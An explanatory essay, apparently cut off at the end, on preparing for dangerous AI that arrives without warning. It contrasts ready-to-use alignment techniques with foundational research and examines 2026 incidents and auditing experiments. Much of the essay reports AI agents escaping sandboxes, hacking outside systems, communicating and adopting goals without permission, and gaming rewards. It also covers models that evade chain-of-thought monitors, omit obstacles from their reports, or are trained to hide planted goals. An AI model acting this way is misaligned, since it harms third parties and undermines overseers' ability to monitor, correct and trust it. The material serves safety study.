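# Ready-to-use alignment techniques and foundational science as preparation for dangerous AI that arrives without warning

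## What does it mean to prepare for dangerous AI that comes without warning?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Most plans for aligning very capable systems assume there will be time to prepare. Researchers expect to see small failures before large ones, and many expect AI systems to be doing much of the research by then. But a dangerous system could appear before any incident had warned people and before any AI was good enough to help with the research. To prepare for that case, researchers can finish tools that people could apply at once, or do basic science that becomes useful only after more work. Work on one mostly takes time away from the other, so it matters which helps more.

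### How a model gets its goals

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first pretrain it by having it predict each next fragment of enormous amounts of text. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the values slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, useful or harmful. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The model imitates examples of good answers and goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a person or an automated test scores each attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced high scores.

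Developers don't write goals into a model directly. They train it by rewarding what looks good to a scorer, which is usually, but not always, close to what they want. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes a model that writes code and also corrupts the test environment, so that the code seems to perform better than it does. (Transformative AI is AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution.) If the scorer misses the trick, training reinforces it. Karnofsky doubts that anyone knows how to train for alignment in the full sense, where a system pursues what people would want if they understood everything it was doing. More modest properties look easier, such as honesty or corrigibility (letting people alter the system or shut it down), but he sees no clear way to train for even these rather than for the appearance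 of them.

How much this matters depends on what the system can do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for addressing severe harm, which they define as incidents big enough to significantly harm humanity. Their reference point is a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They count a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. This definition excludes misuse by a person and honest mistakes.

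Here, a dangerous AI system is one capable enough to do severe harm if its goals turn out to be wrong, so even a well-aligned system can be dangerous. Shah and colleagues point out that developers of most technologies can release them in stages, watch what goes wrong and then fix it. Developers can't rely on this approach when the harm could be severe. Shah and colleagues compare the problem to the one faced by Manhattan Project scientists who worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis.

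### Warning signs and the automation window

In the no-warning scenario, a dangerous AI system appears without earlier incidents or gradual signs that would leave time for new research. A sign that comes too late to act on does not count as a warning, so the 2026 tests in which AI agents attacked outside organisations do not settle whether the world has had one.

The automation window is the time between AI becoming able to do most alignment research and AI becoming dangerous enough that alignment must already work. The closest published idea is the "sweet spot" in Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025), a zone in which AI systems can radically improve safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the defences in place. He is not confident that this zone will exist, and even less confident that it will last. An earlier post, *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, puts the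 end of the zone at the point where AI has both the capability and the motivation to take over, so by that definition better alignment would lengthen the zone.

Warning and window can come apart. The months in this timeline are invented, and count from an arbitrary start.

| Path | First alarming incident | AI can do most alignment research | AI becomes dangerous | Warning | Automation window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
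| Gradual | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Warned but rushed | Month 0 | Month 18 | Month 18 | 18 months | None |
| Sudden | None | Month 18 | Month 18 | None | None |

On the "warned but rushed" path, people have a year and a half of bad news to learn from, but they have to do all of the learning themselves because the first system able to do the research is also the first one they must get right. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) expects a similar path. It argues that general AI will not arrive at a single moment, so there will be no clear gap after AI reaches expert level at AI research. Smooth progress may therefore give people warnings without giving them a period in which AI could safely do the research for them.

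A window could also open too late to be much use. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers the possibility that AI automates research on AI capabilities first and the rest of science later. If alignment depends on the skills needed for the rest of science, much of the time it needed will have passed by then. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* reports that some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to be done in a critical window of 6 to 12 months. The paper disputes the premise of that forecast, that alignment research is slow because of a shortage of intelligence and will speed up as models improve.

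### Two kinds of preparation

A ready-to-use technique is a method that existing staff could apply to a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) within days or weeks, without further research. One example is an alignment audit, in which a team systematically searches a model for hidden goals or harmful tendencies before the company releases it or relies on it internally. Another is a training fix, which changes the model's training to remove or prevent an unwanted behaviour, for instance by adding examples that teach it to admit when it has failed at a task.

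Foundational research is work on how AI systems learn, represent and pursue goals, and it must be developed further before it can be used in practice. It includes agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. It also includes the science of deep learning, the study of why training produces the behaviour it does and whether that behaviour could be predicted from the data and the training procedure.

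Ready-to-use techniques and foundational science are two ends of a scale of lead time, the research and engineering time still needed before a result can be used on a frontier model. An audit that a company already runs has a lead time near zero. The lead time for agent foundations is probably years, with a real chance that nothing usable ever comes out. Much other work falls in between, including interpretability, the attempt to read a model's computations from its internal states. In 2025, Shah and colleagues hoped interpretability would one day catch models that only pretend to pass their tests, but judged that it was not yet good enough and still needed "basic science". Lead times shrink as people work on the methods, so estimates of them need dates.

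### Being ready at any moment

Computer scientists call an algorithm "anytime" if it can return a usable answer whenever someone stops it, and a better one the longer it runs. The phrase "anytime alignment" applies the same idea to AI safety. It appears in an appendix to Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022). By "most important century", he means the possibility that advanced AI makes this century the most consequential in human history.

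One question in the appendix is how hard alignment will be. Karnofsky suggests approaching it by imagining that transformative AI suddenly looks possible within a few months, using existing techniques. The researcher then writes down the specific practices a developer should follow. The developer might train an AI to do one helpful task, such as a specific kind of safety research, run small sandboxed experiments before the full training, try different approaches until the AI behaves as intended, and then train more broadly while limiting what the system may do. Next the researcher estimates the probability of catastrophe under that plan, shows it to people who disagree, and works through their reasons. Karnofsky did not think the sudden scenario was necessarily likely. The plan was mainly meant to help measure how hard alignment is, though it could also be used in an emergency.

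Six months later, in August 2022, Karnofsky carried out a version of the exercise himself. His essay imagines a company, "Magma", that could build transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years to take special precautions. Magma breaks hard tasks into pieces that people can judge, sets AI systems to argue against each other, trains on adversarial cases, closes security holes and tests constantly for signs that these measures are failing. Karnofsky notes that reading a model's internal states would help with nearly all of this, but that researchers could do little of it at the time. He concludes that the risk is serious but not inevitable. A later talk, *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, borrows heavily from his analysis. The speaker sets out what developers would in practice do if they had to align a powerful system fairly soon, asks how that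 plan might fail, and judges research directions by whether they would help.

By 2025 a leading developer had adopted the term "anytime" for an approach whose mitigations it could put in place quickly if necessary. Shah and colleagues conclude that the company needs such an approach because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore favour measures that "can easily be applied to the current ML pipeline", the process companies already use to train models. They acknowledge that these empirical measures are imperfect, and that some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. They leave foundational work out of the plan but recommend, in their list of limitations, that someone fund it, naming agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification).

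Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's authors, explained the reasoning to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. Because nobody knows the timeline, DeepMind keeps its portfolio somewhat diverse and accepts that some of those options will make little sense if AI develops at the fastest pace.

The plan aims to be "anytime", but much of it falls short of that aim. Shah and colleagues call the whole plan a research agenda with many open problems. A measure can fit into the current training process without being something a team could start using next week and trust. For instance, a central part of the approach is using AI systems to help people judge outputs that are too difficult for them to judge alone, which is a research programme in its own right.

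### Would there be a warning?

DeepMind's plan is designed for short notice, but not for a sudden leap in capabilities. Shah and colleagues write that if AI went in one step from the chatbots of the time to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. They instead assume approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. The assumption allows for surprises, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Under this assumption, developers can test their methods on each generation of models and prepare only for the next few steps up in scale. DeepMind can also put off addressing some risks, including those specific to superintelligence, until there is more evidence about them.

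The evidence for smooth growth is decent. Grace and colleagues searched the history of technology and found several sudden jumps, some worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but few relative to the effort spent looking. For AI, Shah and colleagues cite work by Owen showing that scores on broad benchmarks stay predictable to within about 20 percentage points when training compute grows tenfold. Progress on single tasks is less smooth, but they found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. They describe two, one on math word problems and one on a test that researchers had chosen to trip up language models, and both involved roughly ten times more compute.

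But an error of 20 points is large if the ability in question is breaking out of a secure system. The authors also acknowledge a gap in their approach. Someone outside the company could find a new way of prompting or equipping a model that is already on sale, giving users everywhere abilities that nobody had tested for safety. They also rely on wide release to reveal what a model can do, which doesn't help with a model that a company uses only internally.

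Deferring work on a risk is safe only if someone keeps checking whether the reasons for waiting still hold. One example is goal drift, the possibility that a system that learns a lot while running could change its goals. Shah and colleagues set this worry aside partly because AI still seemed poor at learning new skills on the spot, and pointed to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. AI scores on the original set have since risen substantially, which weakens that reason for waiting, though it doesn't show that goals drift.

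The larger difficulty is that AI progress can be continuous relative to its inputs and still be very fast in calendar time. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, research effort can itself grow explosively. Shah and colleagues use a standard growth model to show when this leads to faster-than-exponential progress. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into it, and let A's proportional growth rate be θ·I^λ·A^(−β), where θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how much harder each further gain becomes. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort rises in proportion to A, and dA/dt becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is then faster than exponential whenever r = λ/β is above 1. The best data come from computer chess, where Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In areas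 with poorer data the median estimates are above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. The model overstates the speed of progress by leaving out the computing power that experiments need, and understates it by leaving out growth in the stock of computers. DeepMind treats the question as open and plans for the possibility of very fast progress.

Filan told Albanie that this combination had confused him, because a plan of testing and adjusting seems to need calendar time. The paper's answer is that AI will also speed up safety work, so a jump in calendar time looks ordinary relative to the amount of thinking done to prepare for it. That answer assumes an automation window. Without one, progress could be smooth relative to compute and research effort and still be too fast for the people who were supposed to respond.

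People who expect a fast takeoff, in which AI moves very quickly from systems like today's to vastly more powerful ones, see less reason to count on any warning signs. In the February 2022 appendix, Karnofsky framed the dispute as whether the importance of AI will be common knowledge while there is still time to work on solutions, or whether it will take the world by surprise. I. J. Good described the second possibility in 1959, in a passage quoted by Shah and colleagues. He wrote that no "mechanical brain" would be really useful until it was near a critical size, after which the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. On this view, the last month before the change looks much like the month before it, so a calm present is little evidence of how much time remains. Good's premise has not held up, since language models became useful well before any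 of them could design a successor alone. But Karnofsky observed that big, fast jumps remain central to the views of those who most confidently expect failure.

Dangerous AI could also arrive without warning even if there is no sudden jump in ability. Karnofsky argues that if developers punish bad behaviour and trust the model once the behaviour stops, they may in effect train it to be patient and misbehave only when it would succeed. Such a model's record would look as clean as a safe model's. Smooth benchmark curves are no evidence against this, because they track models' abilities rather than whether models are hiding bad behaviour. This route to a no-warning scenario is harder to rule out than a sudden jump in ability.

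## What would the first weeks demand of a technique?

The people responsible for a dangerous system have much the same jobs whether it arrives through a sudden jump in ability or by hiding its behaviour. They have to notice the danger, limit what the system can do, work out why it behaved as it did, repair it, test it again and decide whether to carry on. Companies already plan along these lines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out steps for critical safety incidents, starting with detection and triage, followed by investigation, mitigation and response, and then reporting outside the company.

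A technique helps in those weeks only if people can run it. That takes staff who have used it before, code that works on a frontier model inside the company's own systems, and spare computing power. The company also needs to know how often the technique is wrong, and someone must have the authority to act on its results. A research paper usually describes the method and reports results on a smaller model. Suppose a paper reports a detector that catches 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day, the detector will raise 10,000 false alarms, and the paper won't include a way to decide which alarms to review first. The rates also come from a different model, so nobody knows yet whether they hold for the new one.

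### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in isolated computing environments, with fewer safeguards than its public products. The models worked as agents, acting by themselves over many steps with software tools. Some of them escaped isolation, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never planned to release.

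Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside test environment had internet access by mistake, and that the models used this access without breaking out of the environment.

OpenAI's case is better documented. Its August dates come from two more OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, was not involved in the breach.

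| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent in a training run reaches the internet without permission | −46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after a service outage | −6 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent | 5 |
| 19 July | An alert reaches OpenAI's security staff, who begin stopping the tests | 8 |
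| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public | 10 |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra because of its hacking ability | 27 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | 38 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large reinforcement learning run | 48 |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training again after another model gets online | 71 |
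| 29 September | The press reports that OpenAI has withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | 80 |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | 82 |

### Noticing

On 12 May an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs left a note for other agents, although the company intended them to work separately. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online. But the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how the agents were communicating or how much it mattered. They treated the problem as a security fault, and their colleagues had rebuilt the service by 8 July. Agents got back onto the internet the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several early warning signs or failed to act on them.

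Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before anyone knew whose agent was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came three days after Hugging Face's public notice. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports another case, in which an OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems on 18 June while researching health spending. OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities until almost three months later.

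OpenAI already had a method for catching this sort of behaviour. It used chain-of-thought monitors, AI systems that read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, on many of its frontier training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the July tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because the investigators had improved the monitors using what they learned from the incident. This also makes it weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a different incident.

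The technique therefore met most of the criteria for readiness. It had working code and experienced staff, and the company was already paying to run it, but nobody had extended it to the tests where it was most needed. Extending it is expensive. OpenAI now runs cheap detectors on everything its most capable models produce and passes suspicious cases to slower, more expensive AI investigators. The company estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. A team that had only read about the method would have to find that capacity during an emergency.

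People also have to believe the alerts. Anthropic used automated monitors to check its training environments, the tasks and scoring systems on which models practise. In some cases human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A tired reviewer can easily dismiss a warning if nobody knows the monitor's error rate.

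### Limiting use

Stopping the agents required no research. OpenAI's staff began ending the tests on the day of the alert, one day before they knew about the link to Hugging Face. The company then isolated the research model's weights, the values that make up the trained network, and paused frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then decided about each type of work separately.

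Anthropic's first steps were similar. It stopped outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

These measures are quick because they don't depend on knowing what went wrong. Shah and colleagues propose them as a second line of defence for when training has failed to produce an aligned model. Their approach, borrowed from computer security, treats the AI system like an untrusted insider by restricting its access and monitoring what it does. That can work whether the model is malicious, careless or confused.

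At this step people most need authority, which they can arrange in advance. When OpenAI found in August that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, it slowed the model's development until better safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's safety framework, first published in 2023, required this. There was less guidance in place for the July response. Afterwards, among other changes, OpenAI made clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

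Stopping everything is simpler than stopping only the dangerous part. Even if a paper describes a well-isolated computing environment, someone still has to find every place where the company's models run code and move that work into the new environment. On 18 August, 29 days after OpenAI traced the attack, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs still did not have their new environments.

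### Diagnosis

OpenAI published its diagnosis on 26 August, 37 days after it traced the attack. It attributed the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating to get high scores, continuing with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. On the impossible tasks, OpenAI reported that the hacking test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

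The company could do this because it had kept records of the agents' reasoning and had tools to search them. It also had help from the security firm CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study AI risk, carried out a separate investigation. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

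The cause remains partly uncertain. Elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that fed into the research model, and training then reinforced it. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did later.

Anthropic had made less progress. On 31 August, 32 days after disclosing its incidents, it called its findings preliminary. It suspected that the models had used motivated reasoning to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and that they had been reckless in pursuit of a narrow goal. It did not yet know to what extent the models had realised they were on the real internet, or whether they had knowingly ignored signs of it. Anthropic was rerunning the models with small changes to their surroundings and applying interpretability methods. No existing method quickly and reliably shows what a model believed when it acted, and this is one place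 where the lack of basic science slowed the investigators.

To test one possible cause of the July incidents, Anthropic built a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known fault. It trained the model on 80 real environments in which cheating could earn a high score. In simulations the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The model did not behave as badly before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused the July incidents. Anthropic doesn't think they were the only cause.

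An alignment audit would also belong at this step, if people knew how much it was likely to miss.

### Repair and the 18-month gap

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has argued that at any given time it would take about 18 months to turn the best current alignment idea into working code, run some basic tests and deploy it. He concluded that forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive should make little difference to what researchers do. In his view, unless there is a real chance of a takeoff within about 18 months, they should keep looking for better ideas, whether they have 10 years or 100.

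Critics replied that people can work on the gap itself. If time is short, an obvious priority is to pay engineers to build the best current idea into the models that companies use. That work might be wasted if AI is decades away, because better ideas would replace the current one. They added that some ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines, so "find better ideas" gives little guidance. Wentworth accepted that the length of the gap matters. He said that if deployment took five years, he would care about the chance of a takeoff on that timescale.

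So the disagreement is mostly about whether AI could become dangerous before the next idea is ready. Wentworth pointed out that most forecasters were very confident that a takeoff would not come within 18 months. But Shah and colleagues consider 2030 a plausible date, which leaves time for about two 18-month cycles from late 2026.

The 2026 repairs took much less than 18 months. OpenAI added stronger isolation, network controls and wider monitoring, and restarted its large training run 39 days after tracing the attack. In about a month, Anthropic built and deployed a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation.

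But these extended methods the companies already had. Anthropic had been building tools to catch bad behaviour in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than those tools could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems and restored each one only after it was fixed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Much of the work behind the August response was therefore complete before the July incidents came to light.

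A method can also be ready for one purpose and not for another. Anthropic had to modify the classifier it used on its tests before using it in reinforcement learning, because training with the original might have taught a model to hide bad behaviour from the monitor. At the end of August, some environments still needed an updated version, and others needed a manual review.

Training fixes took longer than containment. OpenAI wanted its agents to stop safely when a task is impossible, distrust instructions from other agents and stay within their permissions over long tasks. On 26 August it was still developing training environments for these skills, though it had already put many of its advances into its next generation of models. It credited Astra's better behaviour partly to several long-running projects.

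The quickest repair of the year was a return to an earlier version of a model. In February, Anthropic saw that Mythos Preview, then in training, was learning to please an imaginary reviewer and to game a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a version saved before this behavior appeared and changed the training environments that had caused it, losing three days of training. This worked because someone noticed the problem early and a clean earlier version existed.

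All this supports Wentworth's critics on the narrow point that companies can shorten the gap a great deal if they do the engineering beforehand. But neither company was deploying an untried idea, so we can't learn much from that year about how long deploying one would take.

### Testing again

A repair needs a test that the repair team did not, in effect, train for. After the breach, OpenAI built a new test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and added bait for models that would rather attack the surrounding systems than do the assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that had played a small part in the breach, took the bait in 56% of runs. According to OpenAI, Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra also did better at respecting boundaries in a new suite of alignment tests.

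The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, got a less reassuring result. It simulated the summer's incidents with Astra, and the model wrote malicious code for a software project outside its task and created fake identities to deceive developers. Transformer, an AI newsletter, presented this result alongside a comment from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the breach, who suspected that OpenAI had suppressed specific behaviours without changing what caused them. The result is consistent with his suspicion but doesn't prove it.

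Models can also tell when someone is testing them (evaluation awareness), so a good score may reflect how a model behaves when it thinks people are watching. A team that wants to retest quickly therefore needs held-out tests, ideally kept by someone else, and some idea of how often a bad model would pass them. A paper describing a new test can supply neither, and a test loses much of its value once developers have trained against it.

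Tests can still stop a release. In late September, OpenAI decided not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the model had not met the company's safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in remarks relayed by UA.News that the model fell short on keeping to the boundaries of its task, getting authorisation for its actions and communicating with the user. Withholding a model, like stopping one, is a ready-made response, but it depends on a test that people trust enough to act on.

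### Deciding whether to resume

OpenAI's first restart of training for its most capable models lasted 23 days. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused that training again.

This time OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the research environments before it let training resume. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the agents escaped isolation, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated when they should not have been able to. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October.

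The safety evidence behind that decision is limited. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that a determined agent could exploit. OpenAI also ran the tests and judged the results itself. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two groups had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

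OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card (the safety report that goes with a release), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 off the market. It also showed more evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's decisions to resume depend heavily on that monitoring, so its own results give some reason to trust the next one less.

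People need to set the standard for resuming before they know the results. Anthropic came closer to this in the spring, when it required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. Without such a standard, the decision is left to the people whose work has stopped, and each day of waiting delays that work further.

### What the 2026 cases had that a no-warning case would lack

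OpenAI calls the July breach a "warning shot". In the no-warning scenario the first serious failure would be the one that matters.

In 2026 the developers could still stop their systems. The agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before OpenAI noticed, but they took only limited private data, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The company then had weeks to investigate while work on customer products continued. A system capable of severe harm might do it in the eight days between the breach and the alert. Even a 30-minute rule helps only if the system needs longer than that to do something irreversible and cannot prevent people from switching it off.

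Investigators could also read much of the agents' reasoning because the agents wrote it down. Some agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised and continued anyway. If a model had learned to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, investigators would have far less evidence, and the diagnosis that took OpenAI 37 days could take much longer.

Both companies also used capable AI systems to read transcripts, watch other models and attack the companies' own defences, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Without an automation window, staff would have to use weaker models or none.

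## How much can an audit find in a short time?

Suppose a company has two weeks to decide whether a new model hides a dangerous goal, and its auditors search hard and find nothing serious. How reassuring that is depends on how often an audit catches a serious fault when there is one. Nobody can measure this rate on natural faults, because nobody has a list of the ones that audits missed. Researchers therefore plant faults in models, have auditors examine them without knowing what the fault is, and count how often the auditors find it.

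### What auditors do

Most of an audit is behavioural probing, in which auditors put the model in situations where a bad tendency might show and read what it does. In one scenario from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model plays a company assistant that has been giving the company's private techniques to students. The scenario includes emails about a coming compliance scan that could expose this and a maintenance window in which the model could delete the evidence without leaving a log. People can write and read only a limited number of these scenarios, but an agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and leaves people to review the worrying ones.

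Auditors who have the training data can also search it. A semantic search matches passages by meaning rather than exact wording, so it can find the material that gave a model a particular habit. Outside auditors often don't have this access.

Auditors can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, the same text that chain-of-thought monitors read. The model sometimes states a motive there outright, but it doesn't necessarily write down everything that drives its behaviour. This is the first complaint in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of one of Anthropic's audits.

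Finally, auditors can look inside the network at its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite these numbers as a sum of a few patterns, called features, drawn from a very large set. Researchers look at the text that activates each feature and give it a label, such as "fictional content and entities". The labels show roughly which concepts are active as the model works. A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can get one by taking the activations on one prompt and subtracting those on a contrasting prompt. Adding the vector while the model runs pushes its behaviour towards the first prompt, and subtracting it pushes the behaviour away.

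In practice, a developer adds whatever other evidence it has to an audit's findings. For example, the alignment chapter of one of Anthropic's 2026 system cards also covers reports from pilot use and automated monitoring of the model's behavior inside the company.

### The hidden-goal game

Many later tests build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. One group of researchers gave a model a secret objective, and four teams tried to identify it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model aims for a high score instead of what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers planted it with synthetic documents written for the purpose, then trained the model to conceal it when questioned. Three of the four teams identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and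 colleagues, 2026).

That 75% success rate is a weak basis for any general figure. If the teams were independent draws, an exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%. All four were also looking for the same fault in the same model, and they knew there was something to find. The experiment included no harmless models as decoys, so it can't show how often such teams would report a fault that isn't there.

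Marks and colleagues gave later auditors a useful technique. A chat model normally writes only the assistant's replies, but they had it write the user's next message, because a model that has learned to conceal information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

Human teams can play a game like this only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic got round this by building AI agents that could start afresh on every attempt. An investigator agent that could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. In one transcript it used interpretability to guess that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. When it failed, it had often stuck to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had an outer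 agent pool their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents.

Interpretability and training-data search mattered most for winning. That result depends partly on how the objective was planted, because the training data included documents written to instil it, which a good search could find. A goal that a model picked up by accident over months of reinforcement learning may not come from any such documents.

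Anthropic also built agents for narrower jobs, and these did better. One writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, so it is useful only once somebody suspects a particular behaviour. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. Another agent holds hundreds of conversations and doesn't need a named target. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but left people with many transcripts to read. It also worked on a real model, finding several of the behaviours that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.

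### Fifty-six faulty models

Testing tools on a single planted goal can't show which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, some leaned towards Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise but treated everyone else normally.

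Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained them not to confess, either with examples of evasive answers or with a stricter method that also penalised confessions. Among the models that had learned from documents, the stricter method cut the confession rate from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%, according to the team's summary of the work.

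The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. It wrote about 25,000 tokens (perhaps 19,000 words) and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with its target, and most configurations added one tool.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
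| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an open-source auditing program | 30.9% |
| A steering vector meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the helper, which wrote a varied batch of prompts for the tool, ran them all and returned the results. Without the helper, the agent did not use the raw text tool at all in two thirds of its runs. The agent had access to the underlying method throughout, so the rise in success from 35% to 58% came from the engineering around it, the kind of work people can finish in advance.

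Some tools made the audits worse. Under the honesty vector, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent time investigating them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read its summaries began testing for things like self-preservation instead of exploring on their own.

Success also depended heavily on the target. Against the models trained on conversations and given the stricter concealment training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it slightly on both groups with the stricter training. Sparse autoencoders did well on one model, which was quietly hostile to AI regulation. Ordinary chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs and a sparse autoencoder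 raised that to 8, but two of the helper-assisted tools, which need no access to activations, reached 15.

### When a model hides what it can do

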